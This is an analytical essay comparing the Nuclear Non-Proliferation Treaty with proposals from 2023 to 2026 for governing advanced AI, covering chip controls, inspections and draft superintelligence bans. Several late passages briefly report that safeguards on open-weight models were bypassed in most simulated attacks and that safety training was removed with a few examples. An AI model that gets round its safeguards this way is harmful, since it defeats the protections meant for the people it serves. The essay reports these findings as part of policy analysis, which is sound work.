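Kaplow (2015) also argues that because willing countries sign first, governments can learn about one another's intentions from the whole set of non-proliferation agreements each has joined, and that this information affects how they treat one another. Almost every country now belongs to the NPT, so membership of it alone reveals little, and Kaplow therefore built a score from many agreements. On this view, a treaty can matter even if it doesn't change what any member wants, because it helps other governments see which countries to watch.

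The treaty may be better at preventing weapons programmes than at ending them. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative followed countries as they began, completed or abandoned weapons programmes, and found that the non-proliferation system discourages countries from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. One possible reason is that only the most determined governments start despite the rules. The same study found that countries with the technology to build a bomb were more likely to try, but also more likely to stop, because they could easily restart. Australia and Japan wanted to keep much of that technology when they signed.

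### What buys consent

Verdier's model extends the prisoner's dilemma to many pairs of rivals, with the nuclear powers offering each country a deal. In his notation, z is the intensity of a country's rivalry and c is the cost of a weapons programme, so z − c is what the country gains by arming. The nuclear powers can offer a reward a for joining, a penalty d for staying out and a penalty s for cheating. A cheat escapes detection with probability q. The country joins and complies if two conditions hold:

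- a + d ≥ z − c, so that joining honestly is at least as good as staying out
- a + s ≥ (z − c) / (1 − q), so that complying is at least as good as cheating

In the model, if inspectors miss half of all cheats, the reward for complying and the penalty for cheating must together be worth twice the gain from arming. If the nuclear powers punish outsiders more heavily, they must also punish cheats more heavily, because the pressure leads countries with a stronger desire for the bomb to join the treaty.

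With a single treaty, the nuclear powers don't have to negotiate with each country, but they give every member the same reward, including those that would have joined for less. Verdier concludes that they do best to offer the treaty alone to countries with little interest in the bomb, add private deals for those with more interest, and exclude the few that would take too much to win over. South Korea got a private deal in the 1970s. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor unless South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and promised to keep American troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan were among the countries that would have taken too much to win over.

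Verdier then tested the model using the dates when countries ratified the treaty. His largest sample had 157 countries, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states, and 151 of them had ratified by 2002. The table shows how several conditions changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

| Condition | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with a neighbour | −41% |
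| Defence guarantee from a superpower, outside the Rio Pact | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, which links the United States to Latin America | −57% |
| American aid per person above average* | +4% |
| Income per person above average* | −35% |
| Years from 1991 to 2002 | +131% |

*By one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ.

Guarantees mattered far more than money, as West Germany's case suggests. Verdier has no ready explanation for Latin America. The region's governments may have felt less need for a global ban because they already had their own, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. The number of countries already in the treaty had no noticeable effect in this sample, which does not fit well with the view that governments join to conform. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that a global norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, export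 controls or sanctions. Verdier's result is compatible with this, because a norm could influence what governments do after they join.

The study's main weakness is that it explains when countries signed, not whether they complied. Superpowers also chose whom to protect, and may have chosen countries likely to follow their lead anyway. In a further test, Verdier found that countries ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. He attributes this to quarrels among the exporters, which made it easier to stay out, but other events in those years could also explain the slowdown.

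According to the model, the 2008 waiver for India should have led other countries to demand more in return for their consent, because it reduced the penalty for staying out of the treaty. But it reduced that penalty only for a country that already had the bomb.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons's 2022 book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (discussed by Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) in *Roundtable Review 15-35*) studies American efforts to persuade other states. She used archives and interviews to follow Japan, Indonesia and Egypt through three decisions: joining the treaty, extending it in 1995 and accepting the additional protocol on inspections. Cuba's response to the original treaty and South Africa's part in the extension brought the total to eleven cases. She found that Washington more easily persuaded countries with closer ties to the American-led order.

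Gibbons writes that coercion was rare, but Nicholas Miller, one of the book's reviewers, sees a good deal of it in her evidence. The United States and Canada implied that Japan might lose its nuclear supplies if it did not ratify, and the United States threatened Egypt and South Africa. If an implied threat counts as coercion, some governments accepted the unequal terms less freely than one might infer from the membership figures. The book's main weakness is that it relies on American documents, which are better evidence of what the United States asked for than of why other governments agreed.

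Miller's research explains why American sanctions look less effective than they are. For *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way. Pakistan, for example, carried on after losing American aid. But after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington imposed usually failed. Deterrence is harder to prove, because nobody can observe the programmes that sanctions prevented, and exporters tightened their rules in the same years.

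A threat also has to leave its target a way to avoid punishment, because a government has little reason to give in if it expects to be punished anyway. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. Iran's government could conclude from the attacks of 2025 and 2026 that it would be punished even if it gave in.

The Soviet Union is missing from much of this work. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's later book, the political scientist Andrew Coe criticized Miller for neglecting its role. Coe and Jane Vaynman had argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers could stop the spread of the bomb only by working together. If Washington alone had punished its allies for seeking nuclear weapons, Moscow could have exploited the quarrel. Cooperation was feasible only if most countries complied voluntarily, leaving few to coerce.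 Those countries complied partly because they expected the superpowers to hold their rivals back too. In the two-rival example, superpower pressure, like early detection, makes it unlikely that either side will be the only one with the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman supported this with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing their article in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, thought they gave too little weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other. These factors might explain the superpowers' cooperation without any general plan to police other countries. Coe and Vaynman inferred from their theory that the treaty greatly reduced proliferation, but did not measure this directly.

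If Coe and Vaynman are right, great-power rivalry endangers the treaty more than its unfairness does. The Quincy Institute argued in a January 2026 brief that the new arms race gives other states more reason to want their own arsenals and weakens the tools that used to hold them back. At the 2026 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states were better at protecting their own privileges than at enforcing the rules on others.

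### Does civil nuclear help restrain or tempt?

Article IV promises civil nuclear technology to states that renounce the bomb, but that technology also makes a bomb easier to build. *Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article by Fuhrmann, examined this danger using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. India, which received a reactor from Canada, fits the pattern.

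Robert Brown and Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they received IAEA assistance related to the fuel cycle, the part of the industry that handles uranium and plutonium. The IAEA is also the treaty's inspector, so it may be increasing a risk that it has to detect.

A weakness of both studies is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help, so the wish for a weapon may lead to the agreement rather than the other way round. Miller disputed the general link in a 2017 article in International Security. He found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons, and argued that such programmes attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions. These findings can be reconciled, because power stations that depend on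 imported fuel give suppliers leverage, whereas a research reactor or a plutonium separation plant gives a government what it needs for a bomb.

Civil technology can also make it easier for a government to back down. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a state caught working on a bomb is more likely to return to compliance if it can claim that its work was always peaceful, because its leaders avoid the political damage of admitting that they cheated or gave in. But the same claim also helps a government that does not intend to stop.

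### Does slow disarmament cost cooperation?

Many diplomats argue that other states will cooperate less on non-proliferation if the five nuclear-weapon states do not disarm. Jeffrey Knopf reviewed the reasoning on both sides of this "linkage" argument in International Security in 2012, but did not test it statistically. He found the connection plausible but more complicated than either side usually allows, since governments have many other reasons for their nuclear policies.

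Gibbons's cases come closer to a test of whether disarmament affects states' decisions. American progress on disarmament was not a major factor in the decisions she studied. The additional protocol shows why its effect is hard to isolate. Indonesia and Egypt both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement and complain about the five nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament, but Indonesia accepted the protocol and Egypt did not. That record was the same for both countries, so it cannot explain the difference. Egypt's grievance over Israel is a better explanation.

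Eleven cases are too few to rule out a smaller effect. Joining a treaty is also a crude measure of cooperation, because a resentful member can stay in and still refuse new inspections, ignore requests to isolate a violator or block a conference text. Miriam Barnum and James Lo looked for growing discontent in the wording of review conference speeches. Craig and colleagues list their 2020 article among those that do not find the treaty in crisis, but it appeared before the failed conferences of 2022 and 2026.

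Gibbons nonetheless urges the nuclear powers to disarm further. She argues that American influence made up for the treaty's unfairness in the past, and that the charge of hypocrisy will do more damage as that influence declines. Miller doubts this because he sees no clear reason why governments that paid little attention to disarmament before should start to care about it. Gibbons's argument is reasonable, but the evidence cannot confirm it, because all eleven decisions she studied date from years when the United States had a lot to offer and withhold.

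## Proposals to govern advanced AI on the treaty's model, 2023–2026

People who write about advanced AI have borrowed from the nuclear system since 2023, partly because they have few other models. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper comparing ways to govern technology, looks for precedents for controlling powerful technologies with military uses. It finds only one multilateral approach with a strong record, which is to stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use.

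Hardly anyone wants to copy the whole NPT. Most proposals take one or more of four parts of the nuclear system:

- an international inspectorate like the IAEA
- an exchange in which countries accept limits and receive technology, as in Article IV
- a ban on spreading the technology beyond those who already have it, as in Articles I and II
- export rules agreed among the few countries that make an essential input, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

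### Inspectors for AI developers

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models). It could inspect systems, demand audits, test systems against safety standards and limit their release.

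This authority would be more powerful than the IAEA, which reports violations but does not license reactors. It would also inspect the leading developers, including OpenAI, whereas the NPT requires inspections only in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. OpenAI's leaders therefore proposed inspections like the treaty's, but without its two classes of states. They did not say which governments would control the authority.

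Altman repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. He also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". That warning is hard to reconcile with a treaty that reserves a technology for a few states.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has moved further from the nuclear model. He earlier wanted an international body resembling the UN's climate science panel and the physics laboratory CERN, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. In July 2026 he instead proposed an American body modelled on the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most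 advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

Hassabis's plan shares little with the NPT beyond outside testing, but it would let one government set conditions for developers everywhere. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Hassabis offered only one incentive, access to the American market.

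### Technology in exchange for restraint

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), focused on Article IV, the treaty's promise of civil nuclear technology. They asked how poorer countries could share in the benefits of AI, and compared two templates, the global health funds that help pay for vaccines and medicines and the NPT's conditional access to nuclear technology. Under an AI version of the NPT's approach, a country would get models, compute and money if it met safety standards and refrained from certain kinds of development and use.

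Klein and Patrick expected something between the two, with looser conditions than the NPT's, because nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI does. They also thought that strict Western conditions might drive countries to China, which attaches fewer political conditions to its aid. During the Cold War, they wrote, buyers of nuclear technology had to accept the terms because they had no other supplier. This overstates the contrast, since the Soviet Union replaced Canada as India's supplier after 1974.

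O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, developed the exchange into a package for the United States and its allies. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, took his title from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and described the NPT as a loose inspiration. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most capable AI systems developed or deployed on their own territory
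- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
- to keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems, partly through export controls on chips

The leading countries would have more definite duties than the five nuclear-weapon states do under the NPT, since they would have to regulate their own companies and pay for the benefits. But none of the three commitments resembles Article VI, because the leaders would not promise to give up their lead.

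O'Keefe acknowledged that some developing countries think the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short. He wanted the countries receiving benefits to help draft the terms from the start, and suggested offering cash, subsidised use of AI models and computing capacity reserved for running them. He also saw a danger that a country might collect the benefits, leave the agreement and keep what it had received. North Korea similarly kept its plutonium when it left the NPT. A supplier can cut off a model that runs in its own data centre but cannot easily recover a shipment of chips, so the benefits that are safest to share also leave the recipient most dependent on the supplier.

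### Treating chips like uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed an explicit "NPT for AI". An international AI agency would set safeguards, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce them. Countries in the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. They would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner, then introduce supplier audits and security features on the chips, such as location checks. They would start to withhold chips from countries outside the system only after taking these steps.

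Belfield compared the agreement to Article III of the NPT, but it is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which also makes sales depend on how the buying country treats the technology as a whole.

His case rests on how few companies make the chips. Each dual-use item that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, he wrote, while many steps in producing AI chips depend on three companies or fewer. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could run the scheme. Buyers could not stockpile for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that suppliers cannot withhold any AI input the way they can withhold uranium and plutonium.

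Belfield conceded that critics might say the agreement, like the NPT, divided the world unfairly, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He expected the agency to begin without China, but argued that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which American export controls did not.

In principle any country could qualify for chips by complying, whereas Article IX of the NPT limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. But Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies train the most powerful models in a joint project, which would eventually absorb the others. Countries outside the project could then qualify for chips but still have no part in developing the most advanced AI.

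In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a superintelligence strategy that concentrated on stopping the spread of AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their non-proliferation measures mainly target terrorists and other "rogue actors". Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where they went, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. States could agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

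This part of the strategy does not ask the great powers to give up their own AI programmes. To keep any of them from seeking dominance, the strategy relies on rivals' ability to sabotage the attempt. The three men credited the NPT with uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty's rules govern states. Security Council resolution 1540, which deals with non-state groups, is a closer precedent.

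### A ban for all, with two countries in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, wants to ban it for every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement with a preamble modelled on the NPT's. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until developers could build such a system safely, which might take decades.

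Nobody can tell in advance how capable a model will be, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train one:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², it needs neither.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, had taken about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Countries would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could not quickly train a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape inspection.

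The United States and China would accept the same ban as everyone else, but they would run the system as the only initial members of its Executive Council, each with a veto over decisions. Any training run that needed approval, whether in India, the United States or anywhere else, would require written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China could therefore block a training run at an American laboratory, a power over a rival that the NPT does not give any country.

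Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. They say the council could grow and that it imitates "the NPT's Board of Governors". But that board belongs to the IAEA, and no member can veto its decisions. The five nuclear-weapon states' veto over amendments to the NPT is a closer parallel.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft reserves council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

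| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have the technology | Five states, for the time being | Nobody | Nobody |
| States with a special role | The same five | The United States and China | The same five, with 5 of 15 council seats |
| Vetoes | One for each of the five, over amendments | One each for the United States and China, over council decisions | None; most decisions need a majority |
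| Who approves mid-sized training runs | – | American and Chinese inspectors | A new agency; 30 days' silence normally counts as approval |
| States outside | Members may sell them nuclear items only under safeguards | Members deny them AI chips that could lead to superintelligence | The same |

Both drafts would also preserve an advantage for whoever had trained large models before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current AI, and they counted between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the upper limit in mid-2025. A company that finished such a model before the deadline could generally keep using it, but its competitors could not start training one afterward. The NPT's 1967 cutoff for nuclear tests had a similar effect. The advantage would be smaller for AI, because many of the models above the limit are open-weight, so anyone with the hardware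 can download and run them.

Neither draft could easily work with holdouts like India, Pakistan and Israel. Scher and colleagues cite all three and argue that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft therefore allows measures ranging from sanctions to disrupting an outsider's project. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

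### Washington's three groups of countries

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US government created its own hierarchy of countries by regulation rather than by treaty. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups for sales of advanced AI chips.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
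| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with exceptions |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Almost none |

The rule had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's cap, and a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Approved companies could buy far more. Those based in the top group could build data centres in the middle group if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing capacity in the top group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

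The Diffusion Rule classified countries by their relationship with the United States and, unlike the NPT, did not require their agreement. It put India in the same group as Pakistan, although the United States had sought closer ties with India for years. It put ten members of the European Union in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. The European Commission immediately said it was concerned about the restrictions on some member states.

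On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The US government had created these classes itself, and its complaint was similar to the one the Non-Aligned Movement has made about the NPT for decades.

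The administration turned to deals with individual countries. In November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Belfield had named both countries as likely to resent limits, but they bargained with Washington for exceptions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Some buyers still got better access than others, but a government could no longer look up its class in a published rule.

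### Limits on the models themselves

In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to finished AI models. An order froze overnight the American company Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Axios reported that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after talks and tests with the Commerce Department.

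For a few weeks, access to some of the world's most capable AI depended on the approval of one government. The restrictions did not create lasting classes of users, because both companies were negotiating a wider release from the start. But they showed that Washington could restrict a model much faster than nuclear suppliers can cut off a reactor, which keeps running until its fuel runs out. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and used it to argue for permanent rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for binding regulation, by an agency that could block unsafe models as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft.

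The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not yet who else may have it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not describe any. The Chinese account emphasised human control of AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

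American and Soviet negotiators had a tentative text for the NPT's main prohibitions by the end of 1966, and nothing announced in 2026 comes close to that.

### How states outside the leading group have answered

China is a leader in AI but a target of American export controls, and it has presented itself as the defender of countries with less access. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, much as Article IV of the NPT promises nuclear energy "without discrimination". A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In 2026 China again called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one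 led by the United States, according to ITPro.

This position also suits China's interests, because an open organisation would weaken the case for American chip controls and help Chinese companies find customers. India similarly mixed principle and self-interest when it demanded equal nuclear rules in 1967.

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 and used it to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Earlier summits had concentrated on safety. The New Delhi summit focused on spreading AI, using it and making it serve development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). These are the concerns of Article IV, whereas most proposals to copy the NPT begin with Articles I to III.

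The American delegation promoted American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under their own control, and did not ask India or anyone else to renounce anything. Brookings notes that the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which suggests that it may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal institutions for governing AI worldwide. Any treaty on the NPT's model would need such institutions.

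India is therefore getting much of what the nuclear treaty offered its members without accepting a lower status. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India by the time of the summit, The Standard reported, and during it OpenAI and the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services announced a plan to build data centres in the country. But a commercial contract includes nothing like Article IV's "inalienable right". India still depends on American chips and models, and four months after the summit Washington showed with Anthropic's models that it could halt access overnight.

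## Would a two-class treaty for AGI hold?

The NPT's two classes have lasted partly because of the nature of nuclear technology. Bombs need a material that is hard to make, and a test explosion shows who has them. Power stations can run under inspection, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding a weapons programme in time. A country without the bomb loses little when the five nuclear-weapon states add warheads. A two-class treaty for AGI would need something similar on each of these points.

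In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University doubt that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons. They object that AI has too many ordinary uses for governments to treat it like a weapon, that it has no ingredient suppliers can withhold, and that its value rises gradually with quality. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and defends the comparison. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. That is a good reason to study the NPT, but it doesn't show that a treaty for AGI should copy it.

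### A scarce input

A government cannot make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which very few companies can make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips. Three companies make most of the special memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

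Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary and that chips already get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

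The controls can still protect the lead of the largest American companies, but they could not enforce a ban on unapproved training. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes that countries need approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If one government had gathered 660,000 of them in one place and run them at 40 per cent of full speed, it could have reached that limit in about six weeks. With 290,000, it would have taken about 100 days.

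Better algorithms weaken chip controls further, because they let developers do more with the same hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. As algorithms improve, a treaty with a fixed limit on training would permit more capable models every year. To keep the same level of safety, its members would have to lower the limit repeatedly, taking rights away from countries that had accepted the earlier terms.

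As a means of control, chips have one advantage over uranium, which keeps indefinitely. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of use for training the most advanced models about four years after its release, so a country that loses its supplier falls behind fairly soon. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Controlling chips can delay the spread of the newest systems, but it cannot deny other countries a capability for decades.

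### Having it and not having it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty classed countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so nobody had to measure how advanced a country's nuclear program was. The closest equivalent in AI today is the division between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and open-weight models.

That gap is small, and its size depends on who measures it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI made a similar comparison for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A further study, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test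 questions, some public and some private.

| What was compared | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China), December 2026 | 93 days, according to Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), December 2026 | 177 days, according to Raschka |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months, according to Barry |
| Hacking skills, slightly older models | 4–7 months, according to AISI |
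| Public test questions | 4–6 months, according to *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private test questions | 8–10 months, according to *How far behind are open models?* |

The private questions probably give the less favorable figure because developers cannot tune their models to them. On one public index, by contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second, behind a closed model, when it came out in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be wider than any of these figures.

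In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complex cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a downloadable Chinese model had similar abilities. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but Barry's figure agrees with theirs. Restricting the model gave defenders a useful head start, but a lead of a few months would be a poor basis for a permanent legal class.

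Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how good it is. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. Supporters of a treaty can answer that this exception is what worries them. They can also point out that nuclear inspectors already draw lines on a continuous scale, since uranium can be enriched to any level between its natural state and bomb grade.

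That answer works for a rule about future training runs, because governments could set a numerical threshold and check compliance, but it works less well for sorting countries into classes by what they already have. The treaty would also have to define AGI. Forethought defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when a system qualifies. Under a two-class treaty, that committee's decision could change a country's legal status.

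### Civil use without the dangerous part

Because ordinary reactor fuel cannot be used in a bomb, the NPT could offer countries nuclear power while asking them to give up weapons. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so countries lost relatively little if the offer disappointed them.

Harmless and dangerous uses of AI often rely on the same skill. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help a stranger attack it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this protection is easy to remove once someone has the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less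 than 20 cents. That experiment used a closed model whose developer let customers retrain it, so closed models can be vulnerable too.

Hosted access offers a better separation. If a model runs in its developer's data centre, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the protected Claude models in the same tests. A country could therefore get most of the civil benefits of advanced AI without possessing the model, just as it can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant.

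A treaty could restrict the largest training runs and leave ordinary use alone, which partly answers the objection that AI is too general for nuclear-style rules. But AI's generality also makes the bargain riskier for countries that rely on foreign models. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all run on a foreign model, the supplier has far more power over it than a supplier of fuel for a few power stations, because the country has other sources of electricity.

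Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that everyone may use. That seems right for most AI. But treaty drafters have in mind a government determined to train a system that its neighbours think could escape control, and common standards would not help much against that.

### Finding cheats in time

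Unlike nuclear material, chips emit no radiation, but large numbers of them are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a single chip uses around 1,000 watts, so 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling, a tenth of the output of a large reactor. Researchers outside government have already estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

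Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviewed, studied nuclear arms control and concluded that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking a nuclear one, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Gomes favours chips with built-in features that can verify how their owners use them. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so any such scheme would have to deal with millions of chips designed before it existed.

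Timing is the greater difficulty, because inspectors have to detect a violation early and a training run could take only a few weeks. Once the run ends, the developer can copy the model onto a few hard drives. Nuclear inspectors can visit a site periodically because building an arsenal takes a long time, but AI inspectors would probably have to monitor the largest data centres continuously.

Inspectors would also deal mostly with companies, which own about 80 per cent of the capacity surveyed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). AI developers have more reason to fear industrial theft than West Germany and Italy had in 1967, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product.

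### What abstaining is worth as the leaders advance

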